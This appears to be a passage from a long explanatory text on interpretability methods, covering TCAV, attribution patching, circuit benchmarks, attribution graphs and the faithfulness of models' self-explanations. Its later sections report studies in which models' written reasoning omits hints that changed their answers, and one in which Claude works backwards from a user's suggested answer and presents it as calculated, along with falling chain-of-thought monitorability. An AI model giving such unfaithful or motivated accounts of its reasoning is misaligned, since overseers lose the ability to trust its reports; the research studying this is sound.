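2. A program runs the network on both sets, records the activations of one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart.
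3. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept.
4. For every picture x of some class, such as zebras, the program computes how fast the class score rises as the activations move along v.

The result of the last step is the sensitivity

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the rest of the network, from that layer to the class score. If a layer has two activations, the gradient is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

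Even a meaningless set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines, arms for dumbbells (learned from just 30 pictures) and "female" for aprons.

They also tested TCAV on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. A network that relies on the photograph should still do well without captions, so its accuracy on images without them shows what it had relied on. The TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched this accuracy. Fifty people who saw heatmaps instead correctly judged whether the photograph or the caption mattered more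 only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident when wrong as when right.

A high TCAV score establishes that, for most pictures of the class, a small step along v would raise the class score. It does not measure the size of the effect, because it counts only signs. If S is 0.001 for 90 zebras and −5 for the other ten, the score is still 0.9. A high score also does not establish that v represents what its label suggests. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows that a vector labelled "striped" may also encode "red", or stripes on the left of the picture only, and that vectors for one concept in two layers need not have the same effect on the output. Its re-examination of a published use of TCAV in skin-cancer diagnosis found that such entanglement made the explanations uninterpretable, and that the choice of random pictures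 could substantially change a vector's meaning.

The scores can also vary between runs. If S is close to zero for every picture, a slightly different vector can move the score from near 0 to near 1. *α-TCAV* (2026) traces this to the abrupt switch between counting a picture and not counting it, and warns that the variance may persist however many examples the user collects. *E-TCAV* (2026) attributes the variability to the kind of classifier that produces the vector, and reports much steadier scores with another kind.

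### Attribution patching

TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step in a chosen direction. Activation patching measures the effect of a large, realistic change to one component, which is usually what a researcher looking for a mechanism wants. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a language model should continue with "Mary". In a counterfactual version, Mary gives the apple, so the right answer is "John". Let m be the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". The researcher records a component's activation a on the original sentence and its activation a* on the counterfactual one, then runs the original sentence again with a* in place of a. The component's effect is m(a*) − m(a).

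This is exact, but it takes a separate run for every component. Attribution patching avoids those runs by treating the rest of the network as a straight line near a:

m(a*) ≈ m(a) + (a* − a) · ∇m(a)

Subtracting m(a) from both sides gives the estimate:

effect ≈ (a* − a) · ∇m(a)

One backward pass computes the gradients for all of a network's components. According to *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in a network. For 10,000 connections and 1,000 pairs of sentences, that means 3,000 passes instead of about ten million.

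The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly with the activation. In network B from the previous section, changing the hidden unit's activation from 1 to 0 lowered the output by 1. The gradient is 1, so the estimate is (0 − 1) · 1 = −1, which is correct.

Suppose a component's activation is h = 3 and the rest of the network computes f(h) = min(1, h), which rises with h up to 1 and then stays flat. Patching in 0 changes the output by f(0) − f(3) = −1. But the gradient at h = 3 is 0, so attribution patching estimates the change as (0 − 3) · 0 = 0. The component is therefore scored as irrelevant, although the whole output depends on it.

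The remedy is the one that Integrated Gradients uses for inputs. The program averages the gradient over the straight path from a to a*:

effect = (a* − a) · ∫₀¹ ∇m(a + α(a* − a)) dα

As h falls from 3 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first two-thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in h, −3, gives −1, the true change. In practice, a program estimates the average from a few points on the path. With five evenly spaced points (2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3), two of the gradients are 1, and the estimated change is −1.2. With ten points, it is −0.9.

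Real networks saturate in a similar way. Once one token has nearly all the attention weight, a small change has almost no effect, while a large one can shift the weight to other tokens. *AtP* (2024) handles this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the straight-line estimate only for the steps that follow.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, find that most of the error comes from the network downstream of the patched component, not from the curve of the component itself. In their measurements, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component and almost uncorrelated with it, and a correction based on the component's own curvature made the estimates worse than no correction. They add the next term of the Taylor series for the whole network instead:

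effect ≈ δ · ∇m(a) + ½ δᵀHδ, with δ = a* − a

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. For m = h² and a patch from 3 to 0, the first term is −18 and the second is +9, and their sum, −9, is the exact change in m. The ratio of the second term's size to the first's is also useful as a warning. It is 0.5 here, and when it approaches 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

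The correction takes about three times as much computation as one backward pass, so Zhang and Wang apply it only to components with a high warning score. The correction does not help with the saturated unit, because the second derivative at h = 3 is also 0. Their procedure would still flag the unit, since it treats every estimate of exactly zero as unreliable. Splitting the patch into several steps then helps, as it does for integration.

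A simpler option is to directly measure the components with the largest errors. In one test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

### From components to circuits

To find a circuit, researchers need to know which components pass information to which others. In a transformer, every component adds its output to a running sum that later components read, so one can change what component v receives from component u and leave everything else alone. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of that change for each connection, or edge. The version with integrated gradients, known as EAP-IG, uses the score

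score(u → v) = (z* − z) · average of ∂m/∂(input of v)

where z and z* are the outputs of u on the two sentences. For the average, the program blends the numerical representations of the two sentences in several proportions, runs the network on each blend, and takes the gradient every time. If v is saturated for the original sentence, some of the blends will probably fall outside the flat region.

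Blending the sentences takes less computation than blending the activations of each layer separately, but it no longer guarantees the right answer, because the activations may not change linearly as the sentence changes. If h in the example fell from 3 to 0 as 3(1 − α)², quickly at first and then slowly, it would be below 1 for about 58% of the path, and the estimate would be −1.73.

Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores and call them the circuit. To test it, they set every other edge to its value on the counterfactual sentence and check whether the model still answers as before. The counterfactual therefore plays the same role as the baseline in input attribution. If the counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit explains how the model prefers "Mary" to a random name rather than how it chooses between Mary and John.

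### Which methods find the best circuits

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on four language models with up to 8 billion parameters. The tasks were the one with Mary and John (indirect object identification), two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from a collection called ARC. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

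f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component patched. A circuit that recovers none of the model's preference for the right answer scores 0, and one that matches it scores 1. Mueller and colleagues measured f for circuits of many sizes, starting at 0.1% of the network, and computed two totals. CPR is the area under the curve of f against size, and CMD is the area between that curve and 1. A method whose circuits always had f = 1.2 would get a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. CPR rewards it for finding circuits that favour the right answer more strongly than the model does, and CMD penalises it for failing to describe the model.

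The table gives CMD (lower is better) for five of the model-task pairings. The last column gives the probability that a method ranks a true edge above a false one in a separate test, on a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. A dash means the method needed too much compute to run.

| Method | Mary/John, GPT-2 | Mary/John, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | ARC (hard), Llama-3.1 | Known circuit (higher is better) |
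|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – | 0.74 |
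| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

The learned mask has an adjustable switch for each edge, and training turns off edges whose removal largely preserves the output. Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG with blended inputs first on average over CMD and CPR, followed closely by EAP-IG with blended activations, plain edge attribution patching and the learned mask. Methods that score whole components do badly, probably because including a component means including all its outgoing edges.

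Exact patching did far worse on Qwen-2.5 than the methods that approximate it, and worse than random on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it takes so much computation that they had to use fewer examples. They also point to a deeper problem with changing one edge at a time. Occlusion gave both guarantors' signatures a score of 0 because it also removed them one at a time.

A shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop later in 2025 continued the competition. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that averaging four methods gave a CPR of 2.43 for the Mary and John task on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Another team's changes included discarding edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. Its method had some of the lowest CMD scores, such as 0.01 for Qwen-2.5 on the same task,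 but a poor 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on the colour questions, where EAP-IG had 0.14.

The choice of measure can determine which method ranks higher. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) compares an interaction-aware method with MAttr, another recent method, on twelve pairings of model and task from the same benchmark. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits score higher than the full model. But when 1 − CMD is summed over the twelve pairings, the interaction-aware method gets 9.1 out of a possible 12 and MAttr gets 1.0.

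*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports weaker results for EAP-IG than for ACDC, an older and slower method that tests edges by actually patching them. In four models with 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, EAP-IG circuits kept 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79–99%.

Faithfulness scores don't show whether a circuit is the right one either. *CircuitKIT* (2026) looked for the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2, which researchers had already worked out by hand. Three versions of edge attribution patching all scored 1.00 when the test patched components, but 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 when it replaced everything outside the circuit with zeros. The three versions recovered 60–67% of the attention heads in the published circuit. *CircuitKIT* concludes that only this overlap can distinguish the published circuit from another that is equally faithful.

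A published circuit is a research finding and may be incomplete. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) states that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. The correct circuit is known for certain only in artificial networks. To build one, researchers write a short program, compile it into a transformer's weights, and train a second transformer to keep the same circuit with more natural weights. Passing a test on such networks shows only that a method can find the kinds of circuits researchers thought to write as programs.

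### Attribution graphs

Edges between attention heads are hard to interpret if nobody knows what the heads represent. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applied attribution to learned features instead and called the result an attribution graph. Each graph covers a single prompt. They build it in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers, which are the parts that process each token separately. It does so with a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once.
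2. They run the model on the prompt, freeze the attention weights at the values it computed, and add "error" terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
3. With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a plain weighted sum of earlier features, tokens and errors. The activation of each source times its weight is therefore its exact contribution, and these contributions are the edges.
4. They remove the parts with little influence on the output and group similar features by hand.

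The third step is linear, so the saturated-unit problem does not arise there. The approximation comes from the transcoder and the frozen attention. Because attention is frozen, a graph cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another. Large error terms also leave part of the output unexplained.

The researchers check a graph by changing features in the original model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that an intermediate step exists, which a heatmap over the prompt's words could not have provided. They also used this method to find that a model's explanation of how it adds numbers differs from how it actually adds them.

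The researchers reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that the transcoder version of a model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. The first figure is their own judgement and does not measure the share of a model's behaviour that the method explains. The published examples come from the successful quarter.

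It is also an open question whether learned features are the best units. In a second part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues tested how well different units isolate a given variable, such as the answer to a science question. They replaced the units' values with those from another input and counted how often the model's answer changed as predicted. For one model, it did so 82% of the time with selected neurons and 70% with features from sparse autoencoders, averaged across layers. This result may not apply to transcoders, which are a different kind of network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) likewise argues that circuits can be small when their units are ordinary neurons, which would remove the need for an imitation of the model.

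### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, revised in 2026, argues that research on internals has the same weaknesses as the post-hoc methods it was supposed to improve on. The researchers used BERT, an early language model, with random weights, so the network had learned nothing. They gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and searched every layer for directions that correlated with whether the review was positive. Some directions passed the usual significance threshold of p < 0.05. About five in every 100 tests pass by luck when there is nothing to find, but this part of the problem is easy to fix with a standard correction for multiple tests.

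A probe trained on the same random activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance. Random layers preserve some information about the words in a sentence, so the probe can still detect a word such as "terrible". Comparing a probe's accuracy with chance therefore doesn't separate what the network computes from what was already in the text.

The proposed remedy is the null-model test described earlier, with the probe's accuracy as the measure of fit. If none of 20 random copies scores as well as the trained network, the p-value is just below 0.05. In a test with 100 random copies of BERT, sentiment probes beat guessing on every layer of the trained network, but their results were not distinguishable from those on the random copies for any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. In a different model, a probe for the locations of places clearly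 passed in the final layers. A layer that fails the test for sentiment may still contain information about it, but the probe gives no good evidence that training put it there.

A null model can be a fully randomised network, a network with a single block of layers randomised, or a checkpoint from early in training. Researchers can use each to answer a different question. Circuit analysis also needs a null model, because earlier experiments on small networks found many incompatible circuits that fit equally well, even when the weights were random.

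The paper is mainly about such results, and it calls the underlying problem non-identifiability. An explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out the alternatives. Identifiability can fail in two ways. Underspecification means that many explanations fit the same observations, as when several probes fit one set of activations, and the remedy is to allow only simpler explanations. Overdetermination means that the network contains several pathways, each sufficient to produce the behaviour. Restricting explanations to simpler ones does not help in that case, and researchers need more interventions.

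The paper's example of overdetermination has the same form as the loan with two guarantors. Two internal units, P and Q, each copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The circuit with only P reproduces every output of the whole network when Q is set to 0. The circuit with only Q does the same when P is set to 0. Choosing the smallest circuit therefore leaves a tie between these two. But if the researcher intervenes to set P to 1 while X is 0, the whole network outputs 1 and the circuit with only Q outputs 0. Setting Q to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only P, which leaves the circuit with both units.

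A realist about mechanisms can reply that this example supports realism, because the network has one true structure, with two pathways, and a better experiment found it. On this view, conflicting circuits show that the tests were too weak, not that there is no fact about how the network works. Networks A and B from the previous section also support realism, since they compute the larger number in different ways. Researchers are also much better placed to study networks than neuroscientists are to study brains, because they can record every activation and set it to any value.

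*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, without rejecting realism, that realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so identifiability is a precondition for their own claims. That seems right, and experiments have to supply this evidence. The interventions that separate the candidates are easy to list in a network with two units, but in a large model nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate them, and backup pathways may become active only in certain contexts. The paper therefore recommends that researchers report every circuit that passes their tests. Otherwise, an engineer who is told that P is the circuit, and deletes it to stop the behaviour, will find that the behaviour continues through Q.

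## Explanations that language models give of themselves

A language model can describe its own workings in ordinary sentences, which are easy to read but not necessarily accurate. If a bank's language model recommends refusing a loan, people can get an explanation in words in three ways. The loan officer can ask the model for a reason after the recommendation, or have it write out its reasoning first, as a chain of thought. A researcher can also record the model's activations and have a second model, often a specially trained copy of the first, put them into words.

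When a language model is asked for a reason after it has made a recommendation, the reason it gives is fully post-hoc and can't have influenced the recommendation. It could still be accurate, because attention gives the model access to what it computed for earlier tokens, but ordinary training does little to reward accurate reports of those computations. A report on activations is also post-hoc, and it doesn't change the recommendation unless someone uses it to change the activations. Chain of thought, by contrast, can change the answer that follows it, although the question alone may be enough to determine that answer.

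### How a model adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced an answer, and compared that mechanism with the explanation the model gave afterwards. They asked it for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

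The graph showed two groups of features working in parallel. One handled rough sizes. Its features for adding something near 57 fed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which fed a feature for a sum near 92. The other handled last digits, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The researchers found no step that carried a 1.

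The researchers also found that the model uses the feature for 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used it to predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses such features to find last digits.

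The model's explanation describes a correct way to add 36 and 59, so checking the model's sums could refute it only where the model makes mistakes. If the rough estimate were 101 instead of 92, the two groups of features would produce 105, whereas forgetting to carry the 1 would give 85. An engineer who believed the explanation would therefore look for carrying errors rather than errors in the estimate.

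According to the researchers, the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while training shapes the circuits that add according to whether they help produce the right output. The comparison covers one kind of task in one model, and the graph may omit part of the computation. The model also wrote no intermediate steps. If it had written out the column addition before answering, the carried 1 would have been in the text it used to compute the sum.

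### The hint test

Researchers rarely know the mechanism behind an answer, so they usually test chain of thought by changing the input. The hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer changes to the one in the hint.
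4. Count how often the reasoning in these cases mentions the hint.

If the hint changes 100 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 70 of those cases, the score is 70%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they gave models worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six types of hint to test reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought by rewarding successful outputs. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the omissions weren't simply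 due to brevity.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public and 498 questions from two standard collections, MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Hints added as text changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young scored these cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged the cases where the program found none.

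| Hint | Cases | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data about the question contain this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
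| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The figures differ most for the professor hint. The phrase search counted any statement that the professor believed something as a mention, even if the reasoning then gave other grounds for the answer. Depending on what counts as a mention, the models mentioned this hint nearly always or only about half the time.

The rates also varied widely between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and were almost unrelated to model size. Rates for the same model also differ between experiments. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found 39%, Chua and Evans (2025) found 59% in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, and Young found 74.8% or 94.8%, depending on the scoring. Young's hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, and the model may have been updated between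 experiments. Comparisons within one experiment are more informative. In Chua and Evans's test, for example, a DeepSeek model without reasoning training described the cue's influence only 7% of the time, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-R1.

A person who reads only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it contains.

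A newer experiment covers 15 models, including DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, and cues about the user's views. They put each cue either in the user's message or in a document returned by a software tool. The cue either stated the preference or consisted of raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. They also set a stricter standard than a mention, requiring the reasoning to state a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. Their main measure is

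unstated adoption = F · (1 − V)

where F is the share of answers that follow the preference and V is the share of those whose reasoning states the decision. If half of the answers follow it and 40% of these state the decision, unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool, and also when they had to infer the preference. Unstated adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools than for cues in the user's message. Instructing the models to attribute all relevant information to its source narrowed this gap for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mostly or entirely because unstated adoption rose for cues in the user's message. Longer reasoning reduced unstated adoption in OpenAI's GPT-OSS models but had no clear effect in DeepSeek V4 Pro. With a second judge, V was higher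 for every model, but the main findings held. The earlier tests, which put every hint in the prompt, may therefore be a poor guide to how openly a model uses the documents it retrieves.

### What the hint test leaves out

The hint test can count too many cases of influence, because some answers are unstable and would have changed without the hint. A tester could check for this by asking the original question several times. The test can also count too few, because it ignores cases where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway, although the hint may still change how it gets there. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) looks at 100 questions with a hint, including 37 for which the model had already chosen the suggested answer without it. Even for those 37, far fewer steps of the reasoning affected the answer once the hint was present.

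A cue can also influence a model's answer through its written reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions the cue. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tracks the probability of a planted answer as a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 writes its reasoning. When the reasoning didn't mention the cue, the probability reached one half about 35% of the way through if the cue was misleading evidence, and about 72% of the way through if it was only a suggested answer. The experiment had no matching comparison without cues, so the later rise may partly reflect the model's normal tendency to settle on an answer near the end. But the unmentioned cue still appears to have influenced the answer through the reasoning.

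Reasoning can be unfaithful without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether river A is longer than river B, then also answers yes when asked whether B is longer than A, and justifies each answer differently. At least one justification is wrong, and the contradiction suggests that something other than the stated reasons produced the answers.

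Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists their tests: asking for the answer early, inserting mistakes, paraphrasing the reasoning, and replacing it with meaningless tokens. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, the model didn't need it. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied with the task. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure the consistency of outputs, not what happens inside the model. They are right that the tests do not identify a mechanism, but the tests are still a valid way to find out whether the reasoning influences the answer.

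### When the task requires the reasoning

Defenders of chain of thought reply that hint tests use questions a model can often answer without reasoning, so the model doesn't have to write out the important steps. One such defence is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, a 2025 post by Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models. The argument is strongest for tasks with many steps. If a model can't compute an intermediate result and use it within one pass through its layers, it has to write the result down, where a reader can also see it.

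*Many Biases, One Circuit* (October 2026) partly supports this reply. It tests the model Tulu on arithmetic and knowledge questions that Tulu answers correctly without a cue, adding the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X is a wrong answer. At the last stage of Tulu's training, reasoning before answering reduced how often it adopted the wrong answer from 90% to 1% for arithmetic, but only from 96% to 65% for knowledge questions. Working out a sum gives a result that can outweigh the suggestion, while reasoning about a remembered fact apparently does so less often. A keyword search of 109 reasoning texts in which Tulu or another model adopted the wrong answer on knowledge questions flagged two, and a reading of those two found no reference to the cue.

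But text that a model needs for its answer can still misstate where a step came from. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't compute that cosine directly. The attribution graph showed it working backwards from 4 to a cosine of 0.8, which it then presented as a calculated value. When the researchers suggested other answers, the reasoning changed to fit them. When the problem used the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed a real calculation, and the answer did not follow the suggestion.

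Developers also read reasoning texts to monitor what their models do. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra compared with its previous models, in a safety document that Gizmodo quotes.

### Training models to report on activations

Additional training might teach a model to describe its computations, even if ordinary training doesn't. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to answer three kinds of question: which inputs activate a given feature, how patching an activation changes the output, and how removing part of the prompt changes the output. Existing interpretability methods supplied the correct answers. For the first kind of question, the researchers replaced a token in the prompt with the feature's direction, and the model had to describe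 the feature, for example as "city names".

The test used 1,550 features of Llama-3.1-8B that were not in the training data. Descriptions from a trained copy of the model scored about 76 out of 100 for similarity to the reference descriptions. Copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5, and an untrained copy of the model scored 40. A language model judged the similarity, and it agreed with people about 81% of the time. The reference descriptions are rough too, so a score of 76 doesn't mean that 76% of the descriptions are true. When another model used the reference descriptions to predict where features would be active, its predictions correlated with the real activations at only 0.43, compared with 0.45 when it used the trained copy's descriptions.

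Li and colleagues conclude that a model's privileged access to its own internals helps it explain itself better than another model could, but their results suggest that this advantage comes largely from having similar activations. The larger Llama-3.1-70B scored lower than the target model, at 64, but reached 74 after the researchers trained a conversion between the two models' activations. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77. This finding is useful for building explainers, but an advantage based on similar activations is weaker than what people usually mean by introspection.

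Other researchers train a general-purpose model to interpret activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) use a language model, the oracle, that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. In one demonstration, the other model helps a user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without ever writing it, and the oracle names the word. But the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and guess the word from the clues in it, as any reader of that text could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion.

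Giving different models the same text can rule out this explanation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which three models, each with a different secret word, received the same prompt. The reader of their activations gave a different answer for each model, which the prompt alone can't explain.

The reader in that test was a natural language autoencoder, a method that needs no correct answers for training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models:

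1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor receives only the description and computes an activation ĥ.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when ĥ is close to h, and also adjusts the reconstructor to bring the two closer.

The score is the share of the variance that survives the detour through words:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over many activations. If the average squared distance is 0.5 between the activations and h̄, and 0.15 between the activations and their reconstructions, the score is 0.7. The trained autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so they lost 20% to 40% of the variance.

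The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data with prompts translated into English but responses left untranslated. The descriptions also contain invented details. For a text about a dynasty, they may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise reading them for themes and repeated claims. In a causal test, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and used the reconstructor to change the activation accordingly. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

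A good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description, an objection that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states in its title. A description could help the reconstructor find the right activation even if its sentences are false, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a similar system by Chalnev. That system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

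The descriptions can still be useful for finding hypotheses. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to the difference between a model's activations before and after additional training. The method recovered the secret word for most of the models tested. It was better at detecting models that narrow training had made broadly misaligned than a method without access to internals, but worse than the best methods for comparing models. Claims in these descriptions therefore need independent tests, as do the reasons a model gives when asked.

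### Representations a model can put into words

Training a model to report its activations raises the question of which activations it could report in the first place. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for them with a method they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in an activation would affect the words that the model produces at that point or later. For layer ℓ they compute

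J = E [ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

Here h_ℓ,t is the running sum of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the sum after the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average covers token positions and 1,000 prompts. The program multiplies an activation by J and applies the model's usual last step, which turns the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the activation tends to make the model produce.

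Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency from an effect in one context. Suppose that, across 1,000 prompts, one direction raises the score for "Texas" by 10 in a single prompt and has no effect in the rest, while another raises it by 1 in every prompt. Their average effects are 0.01 and 1, so the lens associates "Texas" with the second direction.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five on request, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" at intermediate layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the output. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of activations formed by combining a few such word directions. With the J-space suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. The model therefore seems to use these representations for reasoning as well as reporting.

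In another experiment, researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it was not interrupted, and removing the representations that training had added to the J-space largely reversed the improvement. This reversal is causal evidence that some of the representations a model can report also guide what it does.

However, most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. If the features for rough sizes and last digits are among them, that would help explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1 instead, but this is a conjecture because the addition study did not use the lens. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Because it averages the effects of small changes, it can miss a representation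 that matters only in a particular context. It returns a list of words, so a researcher who sees "halfway" still has to find out how the model computed it and what later layers do with it.

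## What trust is and how it is measured

Few people who receive an explanation can test whether it is faithful. A loan officer who reads the reasons given for a model's output, or a radiologist who looks at a heatmap, mainly has to decide whether to act on that output, and developers often provide explanations to influence that decision. Trust was one of the two most common aims in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. But "trust" can mean an attitude, a kind of behaviour or a quality of the machine, and an explanation can strengthen one of these without changing the others.

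### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

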